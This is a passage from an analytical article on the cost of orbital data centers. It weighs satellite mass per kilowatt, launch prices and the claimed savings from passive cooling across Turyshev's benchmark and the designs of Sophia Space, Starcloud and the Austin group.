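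On the left, he calculates that the solar arrays, batteries and radiators of a 1-megawatt satellite weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt. The structure, propulsion, chip packaging and other equipment raise the total to between 34 and 59 kg. At 40 kg, and with free communications and operations, launch and construction together can cost no more than:

$10,000 / 40 kg = $250 per kg, or $40,000 / 40 kg = $1,000 per kg

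The Falcon 9 price of about $3,400 per kg is 3.4 to 13.5 times too high, even without the cost of the satellite. Small customers who share a rocket usually pay more per kilogram.

Cheaper rockets alone would not meet the condition, because even if launches were free, satellites would have to cost at most $1,000 per kg to build. That is less than the roughly $1,200 per kg cost of a new single-aisle airliner, which factories make by the hundreds each year. If SLI's satellites have 40 tiles each, their cost per kilowatt will be about 80 to 300 times Turyshev's ground figure, although their price includes the processors and his figure does not.

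Maintenance adds to the weight. Turyshev's later study includes service robots, spare parts and a reserve satellite, which raise the total to 50–75 kg per kilowatt. His nominal case also needs about 6.6 tons of supplies per megawatt each year, which would cost $22 million to launch at the Falcon 9 price. Sophia Space would do without the robots but would not save much weight, because replacing a sixth of its tiles every year would take about 7 tons per megawatt.

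### Lighter satellites and cheaper launches

Gaalema and colleagues at the University of Austin, whose panels resemble tiles, give the most favorable estimate. They expect more than 100 kW of computing per launched ton, or less than 10 kg per kilowatt. At that weight, Turyshev's condition allows at least $1,000 to $4,000 per kg.

| | Weight per kW of computing | Allowance for launch and construction, per kg | Launch at $3,400 per kg, per kW |
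|---|---|---|---|
| Turyshev's benchmark | 40 kg | $250–1,000 | $136,000 |
| TILE at 10 kg, without a bus | 42 kg | $240–960 | $142,000 |
| SpaceX AI1 at 3 tons | 20 kg | $500–2,000 | $68,000 |
| Gaalema and colleagues | under 10 kg | over $1,000–4,000 | under $34,000 |

Even the Austin satellite would be expensive to launch on a Falcon 9. At the highest ground cost, the allowance would just cover the launch and leave about $600 per kg for construction.

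Most of the difference comes from combining parts in one panel, whereas Turyshev counts the solar arrays, radiators and structure separately. He also allows for aging, shielding, and a margin of 10 to 25 percent on the remaining equipment because spacecraft tend to get heavier during design.

The Austin estimate leaves little room for that. The radiator of each 1 kW panel weighs about 7 kg, which leaves only 3 kg of the estimated 10 kg for the solar cells, chips and wiring, and for the panel's share of the propulsion and communications. In Turyshev's 1-megawatt satellite, the pointing, avionics, propulsion, communications and shielding alone weigh between 1.4 and 8.8 kg per kilowatt. The Austin satellite could be near the low end of that range because it is many times larger and needs only one set of some parts. But nobody has built one, and 10 kg per kilowatt looks more like a target than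 a prediction.

Forethought's case for orbit rests partly on the extra solar energy there. Turyshev's capital-cost condition doesn't count this advantage because it leaves out the cost of electricity on Earth. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.3, that cost is about $5,500 over six years for each kilowatt of computing. Including it would raise the allowance at 40 kg per kilowatt by about $140 per kg, but the satellite's weight makes a much larger difference.

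Launch prices may also fall a long way. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google estimate that they could reach $200 per kg by the mid-2030s if they keep falling as SpaceX launches more. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, says in McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space* that orbital data centers become competitive at around $500 per kg. He estimates that infrastructure costs under $5 million per megawatt in space, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States.

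Johnston's own satellite does not seem to support that threshold. It weighs 4 tons for 100 kW, the same per kilowatt as Turyshev's benchmark. Launching a megawatt's worth at $500 per kg would cost $20 million, more than his entire $15 million figure for the ground, and he apparently counts the $5 million separately. To break even, the satellite would have to weigh half as much. Counting a decade of saved electricity would nearly close the gap, but only if the satellite lasted that long. Johnston is also trying to sell the idea to investors and customers.

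Spreading the costs over time allows a fairer comparison, because a building on the ground lasts much longer than a tile. Take a ground facility that costs $25,000 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, tiles that last six, and an 8 percent annual return for the owners of both. If the computers are busy 90 percent of the time, the cost of each kilowatt-hour of computing, excluding the computers, is:

| | Cost per kWh |
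|---|---|
| Ground facility and electricity | $0.47 |
| Launching the tiles at $3,400 per kg | $3.89 |
| Launching the tiles at $200 per kg | $0.23 |

At today's price, launch alone costs about eight times as much as everything on the ground. If launch cost $200 per kg, 24 cents would be left for the tile itself, or about $2,150 per tile without its processors. That budget doesn't account for the bus, communications, operations or failures. If 10 percent of the hardware failed each year, computing over a six-year mission would cost about a third more by Turyshev's formula.

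A price of $2,150 would rule out gallium arsenide solar cells, the type that brings an array closest to 1 megawatt. Those made for spacecraft have often cost $100 per watt or more, or about $26,000 for a 259 W tile. Silicon cells are far cheaper but less efficient, and they lose roughly a quarter of their output at the temperatures on the front of a tile. Sophia Space may therefore have to choose between an array that produces the power DeMillo describes and one it can afford to build.

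### How much can passive cooling save?

Forethought estimates that cooling hardware is only 2 to 5 percent of an orbital data center's cost. If that is right, even free cooling would save at most 5 percent, too little to make an uneconomic data center profitable.

Sophia Space could reply that the price of the hardware leaves out the cost of launching a radiator. The radiators in Turyshev's 1-megawatt design weigh 5 to 25 kg per kilowatt. At the Falcon 9 price, launching them would cost $17,000 to $85,000 per kilowatt, which may be more than an entire facility on the ground costs. This is a good argument while launches are expensive. At $200 per kg, launching the same radiators would cost $1,000 to $5,000 per kilowatt. The cheap launches that an orbital data center needs would therefore remove most of the advantage of a lighter cooling system.

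The tile would also have to be lighter than the parts it replaces, and that is not certain. It still has a radiator, and it saves weight only by using one panel for several jobs. In Turyshev's estimates, those parts (the solar arrays, batteries, radiators and chip packaging) weigh about 32 to 41 kg per kilowatt, or 8 to 10 kg for a tile with 240 W of computing. A 10 kg tile would save nothing, while a 5 kg tile would save roughly 12 to 20 kg per kilowatt.

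Saving pump power is a weaker argument for tiles. The pumped cooling loops that most rivals plan should use only a percent or two of a satellite's power, while a tile with gallium arsenide cells loses about an eighth of the cells' output because they run hot.

DeMillo told Payload that if a design does not fight physics, it's "cheaper, it weighs less, and it's more efficient." The weight claim matters most for the cost of a data center, and Sophia Space could support it before the 2027 flight by publishing the weight of a finished tile.
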